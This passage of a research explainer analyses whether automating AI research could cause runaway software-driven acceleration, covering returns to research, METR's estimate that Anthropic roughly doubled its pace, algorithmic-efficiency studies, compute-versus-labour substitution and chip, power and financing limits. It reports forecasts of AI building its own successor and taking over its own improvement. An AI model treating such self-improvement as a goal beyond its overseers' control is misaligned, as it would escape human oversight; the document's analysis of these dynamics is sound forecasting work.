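They set the return to research, the *r* of the last section, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The last number is about 6.5, so a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

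The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The three numbers then multiply to roughly 0.6. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

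Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. Staff self-reported the fourfold figure, and they gave it for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also describes only people's own output, which is one part of research effort, since experiments need compute too. These problems suggest that 9% is too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest point may be worth more than the first.

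The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year dates from 2024 and covers only the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 2.5-fold for that stage at the largest scale and tenfold for the whole development process. Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold if OpenAI's hundredfold rise is typical. Putting other values into the same formula moves the threshold a long way:

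| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (the authors' choice) | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 5x (illustration) | 0.7 | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls below 9% and AI research has already passed it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not started, but it shows what companies would have to disclose to settle the question.

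One such number is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' second method treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Older data suggest that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies, but those copies add to total research effort only in proportion to their share of spending. If a point is worth 30% more copies, AI researchers would have to account for about half of research spending to reach the threshold. If it is worth 15%, even the whole budget would barely be enough. No company has published the share it spends on running AI researchers.

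### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also improve faster and faster at AI research but at little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. An AI system might become very good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making training code faster, while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients. Progress in mathematics and programming would then speed up long before most people noticed much change in their work.

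Even within AI research, improvement could come in spurts. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second stage then needed no compute, the whole process would be only twice as efficient, and progress would stall until AI learned to improve the first. Some components also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

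On many benchmarks, a spurt of this kind would look like the start of an intelligence explosion. But narrow progress could also spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything.

### Has progress sped up?

Capabilities were already improving faster before AI did much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new type of model can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop, so identifying such a loop requires knowing the cause of an acceleration as well as its size.

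Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included unreleased models.

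METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not doubled the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

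If so, algorithms must have improved much faster. In the first section's example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from algorithms. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year (12 × 12). If compute still grew fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. Either Anthropic's algorithms have improved far faster than before, or its recent methods raise benchmark scores by more than the old relationship between compute and capability implies.

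METR's estimate could exaggerate progress because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop.

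Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

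Anthropic employees gave METR a much higher figure, estimating in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The gap between twelvefold and twofold is a good reason to distrust the fourfold figure behind Cunningham and colleagues' 9% as well.

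METR's report nevertheless changed some minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The post also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A doubled pace is still much slower than the tenfold acceleration in the last section's calculations, and it doesn't show whether each gain will lead to a larger one.

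### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events:

| Who and when | What would happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR study, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in the same study | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8% by 2029 |
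| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI system can build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI can complete AI research projects that take months | mid-2028, from tentative extrapolations |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (a target) |
| thezvi, November 2026 | AI fully takes over improving itself | possibly within a year, from a "naive extrapolation" |

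Cunningham and colleagues report the first three forecasts, and The Indian Express reports OpenAI's target. The target is weaker evidence than the forecasts because OpenAI has reasons to set ambitious targets.

Much depends on whether time horizons, the task lengths at which models fail half the time, keep doubling every four months. From 12 hours in early 2026, about seven doublings before mid-2028 would bring the horizon to roughly 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. If doublings took seven months again, there would be time for only four, and the horizon would be about 190 hours, or less than five weeks.

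Another disagreement is about research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and recognise dead ends. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. It says taste may be just another skill that models learn later, but accepts that today's methods may never produce it. If taste requires a new idea as important as the transformer, AI could do nearly all the hours of research work and still need people to choose what to work on.

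METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But its evaluators say they are not confident in that conclusion, and they changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times while at Anthropic.

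## How fast are algorithms improving, and can they improve without more computing power?

If METR is right that extra compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, then better algorithms and data caused it. Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms and data normally improve. They also disagree about how much of that improvement would continue in a software-driven explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed.

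### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different years need to reach the same result. A simple case is training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time for this task 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

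Most estimates combine data on many models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to do this. Researchers can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast that minimum falls over time. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date.

Data for both methods are scarce because developers rarely publish their training compute. Comparing individual models can also give implausible results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement if it continued at that rate for a year. Statistical models avoid such results but need doubtful assumptions. One of Ho's models assumed that every developer has equally good software at any given time, and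 a critic calculated that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

The threefold yearly gain in many forecasts comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the study and notes that better algorithms had contributed less than growth in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold gain in a 2025 study, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated threefold. The table also includes Ho's current best guess and the estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

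| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the main training run | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly the main training run | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Matching an earlier model, all training | 16x to 60x measured, 20x expected | 2x to 200x (80%) |

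The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 study left out post-training, the further training that follows the main run, which has since become much more important. The result also depends on the method, and other ways of analysing the data in the 2025 study gave tenfold and twentyfold instead of sixfold. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

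### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figures are the highest because they measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. An intelligence explosion needs frontier progress, which is how much the best models improve through better algorithms at a given amount of compute.

MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025 using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen scores on the index, it drew a line through the models that had set a record for reaching that score with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, which means it halved every two to three months. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

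A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable, and that models like Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability, inflated the result. Leaving out Grok 3 and another such model lowered the average to 44-fold and didn't change the median. Even the commenter's own forecast for one high score implied that the compute needed to reach it would fall 13-fold in the following year, so threefold looks too low for catch-up progress.

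Catching up is easier partly because a strong model can produce training data for a weaker one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of its training compute. This saving was possible only because BERT had already been trained. Distillation alone cannot produce a model better than the best existing one.

Catch-up progress still matters to an intelligence explosion, because smaller models of the same ability let a developer run more AI researchers. It also helps competitors catch up sooner and weakens any limit on AI that relies on counting chips.

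### What has improved

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet Ho points out that their designs are not very different. He thinks most of the improvement came from data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now use carefully processed text, much of it written by AI for the tasks they want models to do.

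The efficiency gain from better training data is hard to capture in one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. The creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

Individual post-training techniques have often improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Teaching models to reason step by step improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but reasoning models also use far more compute to answer each question.

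Running models has become more efficient too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate of about threefold a year from a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the prices of open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Estimates of training efficiency don't capture some useful inventions, such as Flash Attention, which makes training faster without reducing the number of calculations.

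### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 study implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the inventions themselves to find out where that gain came from.

In a first experiment, researchers replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most parts made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

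Next they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs, the design they replaced, at an easy target for loss, and 29 times as efficient at a harder target, which takes more compute to reach. But the advantage of a modern transformer over a 2017-style one hardly changed with size.

They also calculated the effect of changing how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. A rule published in 2020 put too much compute into larger models. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both equally, and its advantage over the older rule grows with the size of the training run.

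Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Combined, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold gain would be 2.5-fold a year over the same period. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, whose value grows with scale, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. Data or untested inventions may explain the 6.5-fold gap between the two totals.

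Bigger training runs can raise measured efficiency without any new ideas. Switching to transformers improved efficiency about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs, and 352-fold at the scale of 2023 runs. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, developers would have missed that further gain of nearly fivefold.

The choice of comparison can therefore make progress seem fast or nonexistent. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model at a time. The efficiency advantage of these transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

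Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. At that rate, the twelvefold gain in the first section's example would take 5.3 years without growth in compute, compared with 2.3 years at threefold a year and just over a year at tenfold.

The evidence for such a large slowdown is not strong. Gundlach and colleagues apply their results to 2023 training runs, which used roughly 100,000 times more compute than the largest LSTM experiments. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' performance. Changing the estimated difference between the two designs' trends by 25% alters the totals, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

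The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Ho observes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data explains more easily. METR's finding about Anthropic is further evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute.

Developers may also have found algorithms that work best at large scale because that is what they were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. An AI research workforce might do the same, although nobody knows how much there is to find.

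Ho concludes that a software-driven explosion is more likely because algorithms are improving faster than older studies assumed, but less likely because that progress depends on scale. He leans against expecting one, but gives about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a single year after AI research is automated.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and training that did not directly produce a released model.

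Automation could multiply research labour while the compute for experiments stays fixed. How much that would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%.

If the elasticity is zero, neither input can replace the other. A taxi company with ten cars gains nothing by hiring an eleventh driver for the same shift. AI research would be like this if every idea needed a full-size test, however much thought went into it. If the elasticity is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable, and researchers could always work out by reasoning what an experiment would have shown.

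Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for the cases in between:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all measured relative to today. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and γ is compute's share of current spending on the two. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at today's level, research effort then cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) times its present level, however much labour is added.

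The table assumes that half of spending goes on compute, that the amount of compute stays fixed, and that doubling research effort doubles the speed of research.

| Elasticity | 2x labour | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 1.4x | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 4.6x | 35x | no limit |

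Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that research could speed up by at most about 30-fold if the elasticity is 0.83. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but not a large speed-up. On these assumptions, research can become ten times as fast if the elasticity is above about 0.77. But the limit depends heavily on the share of the budget spent on compute. If that share is two-thirds, the limit at an elasticity of 0.83 falls to about 8-fold.

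Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, acceleration can sustain itself on fixed chips as long as the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share has to exceed 1, which is harder. If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration can continue only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a human team of constant size could also cause an explosion, which they consider implausible.

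### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, training compute and the cost of renting chips.

The baseline model, which counts all research compute equally, estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. The estimate is this high because companies bought far more compute per employee as the price of compute fell. If that estimate is right, labour could largely replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion.

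Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As training runs grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. In this model, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A value below zero is impossible in economic theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that a hundred times as many researchers would achieve no more than today's number unless they could also run more large experiments.

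Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a ratio closer to nine to one, though it may be based on a different definition of research.

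An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the error changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that such an error could badly distort the estimate of −0.10 in particular, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

The baseline estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 instead of above it, although its margin of error includes 1. Under the assumptions in the table, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow research to become hundreds of times as fast.

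### Ways around the bottleneck

If researchers can learn enough from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training runs, they can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if the ratio stays at a thousand. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small experiments.

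The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments could show what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that some predictions from very small experiments already work and that more research could improve them. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs using tiny models, although they already knew what to look for. But the 2020 rule for dividing compute was wrong partly because it was based on small models. OpenAI's Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale.

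Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, as Forethought notes it has in the past. If every doubling in efficiency let a developer run twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, neither would limit the other, and acceleration would again depend only on whether *r* is above 1.

Whether that happens depends on which experiments are useful. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a test that requires a model as good as GPT-2, but not for one that requires a tenth of the company's chips for a month. Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms improve experiments and the largest training runs equally. Under that assumption, a developer can run no more full-size tests than before.

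Some research, such as making code run faster, needs very little compute. AI could also use extra thought to choose better experiments. Ho suggests that building better training tasks for AI might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but doesn't know how far this could go.

Cheap experiments don't guarantee steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work on this problem costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that agents can run out of easy ideas.

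### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of old data. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a developer randomly assign its research teams more labour, more experiment compute, or both.

The differences in labour would have to be large. According to the table, doubling labour makes research 1.3 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast if it is 2.58, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. With ten times the labour, research would be 1.8 or 4.6 times as fast. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI agents as a cheaper alternative, and a company could give a team ten times as many of those.

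Agents might stop making progress because they lack good ideas, as they did with NanoGPT, rather than because they lack compute. The teams given extra compute as well as agents would help show which was the cause. If those teams also stopped making progress, more chips would not have solved the problem.

The developer would then have to test the teams' best discoveries in full-size training runs. If improvements found in small experiments usually worked at full size too, Whitfill and Wu's baseline model would be the more accurate one. If most failed, the model that requires large experiments would be more accurate, and a software-driven explosion would be much less likely.

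Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would call for the same caution as Anthropic's polls of its staff.

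## How long can computing power keep growing this fast?

A shortage of computing power would slow the growth of training runs. If researchers can find better algorithms only by running ever larger experiments, it would also slow the discovery of ways to make training more efficient. Computing power is growing very fast for now, but training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and they cannot keep doing so indefinitely.

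### What is growing, and how fast

The growth rates people quote for AI compute measure different things. Most of the rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and related Epoch pages.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4x | 6 months |
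| World stock of AI chips, weighted by performance | about 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data centre, since 2024 | about 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest single data centre, since 2024 | about 2.3x | 10 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5x | 20 months |

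Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trend continued in 2026, because there are no good public estimates for that year's closed models. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, which used about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, a source that is running out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, and describes runs of much more than a year as unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow roughly threefold a year instead of fivefold.

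The computing power available to all companies together depends on the world's stock of chips, which researchers measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Future growth may be slower than the 3.3-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The combined computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, because recent purchases make up most of it. Sales growth may have slowed further, though Epoch AI warns that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

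Computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year because the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year and each dollar buys about 49% more performance than the year before (1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). For computing power to grow faster, spending or performance per dollar would have to rise faster.

The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then, so the trend will slow unless someone opens a bigger site. Slower growth at single sites would not necessarily limit training, since Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several sites.

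### How developers divide their compute

A company with twice the compute does not necessarily train models twice as large. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models.

Because this share is small, developers have some room to keep enlarging their best models if chips run short. A company could double its largest training run without buying more chips by raising the share from 10% to 20%. That equals about five months of growth at a fivefold yearly rate. But the company would lose a ninth of its experiment compute, and it could double the share only two or three more times before it had almost nothing left for experiments.

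Coding agents now compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI has given these agents a rapidly growing share of its research compute, but it is unclear how much of that was taken from experiments.

Running an agent also takes less computing power than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The same share of those agents would be about 3 million to 26 million, which includes Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers at one company. A chip shortage would therefore probably restrict large experiments and training runs before it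 restricted the number of AI researchers.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power capacity because chips also improved. It rose about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. OpenAI could outpace the rest of the industry because it started with a small share of the world's chips.

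Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now suggest, they will reach 80% in about three years. Their compute could then grow no faster than the industry's as a whole.

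Anthropic and OpenAI still appear to be gaining share, judging by their spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Some of that money covers higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

### Can companies keep paying for it?

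Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a projection of more than $1 trillion for 2027.

The companies cannot keep funding this growth from their operations alone. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations, which grows about 23% a year. If their combined spending grows 70% a year, it will exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle has already passed that point, but Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

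Investors have made up the difference so far. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies raised about $255 billion by selling shares and bonds in the first months of 2026, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025. It also reports growing worry about a bubble.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly all of it, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. Broadcom and Google, which both profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed,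 but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it didn't.

The case shows that investors will lend against revenue a young company has not yet earned. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for buildouts ten times as large, because Broadcom and Google cannot guarantee unlimited debt.

The table projects a few years ahead, where the limit is clearer. It starts from $1 trillion of capital spending in 2027 and assumes chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year.

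| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2029 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | none | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2.5x | 70% | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 4x | 170% | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion |

One trillion dollars is about 3% of US GDP. Growing frontier compute fourfold a year would require spending equal to more than half of today's US GDP by 2030, and even the present trend would require about 15%. Epoch AI concludes that fourfold annual growth cannot continue unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and each new generation of chips would perform better.

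### Electricity and construction

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI calls power a key constraint on data centres, but so far it has affected where companies build more than how much. The record for power at a single site has more than doubled every year since mid-2024, and Epoch expects compute and power to keep growing through 2030, according to its trends page. Cunningham and colleagues are less confident and list power among the possible limits on compute.

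Developers are short of sites that already have a large grid connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic's data-centre partner Fluidstack is therefore spreading 1.43 gigawatts across five sites, so that construction can go ahead at all of them at once.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company that wants its compute to grow fourfold a year therefore has to plan now for 16 times its present compute, although better chips will supply some of the increase. If it plans too little, it cannot fix the shortage quickly, and if it plans too much, it may owe rent on buildings it cannot fill.

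Local opposition has also stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, $85 billion would build a little over two gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is small compared with $730 billion of spending in one year. Opposition would matter much more if it spread to the few regions with plenty of spare power.

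### Memory and chips

Chips are in short supply now. Epoch AI estimates that the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need to get data quickly makes up 63% of their component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that, according to the investment bank Jefferies, only three memory suppliers are left and tight supply lets them charge much more. When memory costs more, the same capital spending buys less compute.

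Manufacturers are still raising output. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled in three months.

Demand for computing power is growing even faster than supply. Epoch AI reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise found that there was not enough compute to meet demand, despite record capital spending. The effect on AI research depends on how developers divide their chips between research and customers. A company that uses more chips to serve paying customers has fewer for experiments this year but more money to buy chips later.

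### When better AI pays for more chips

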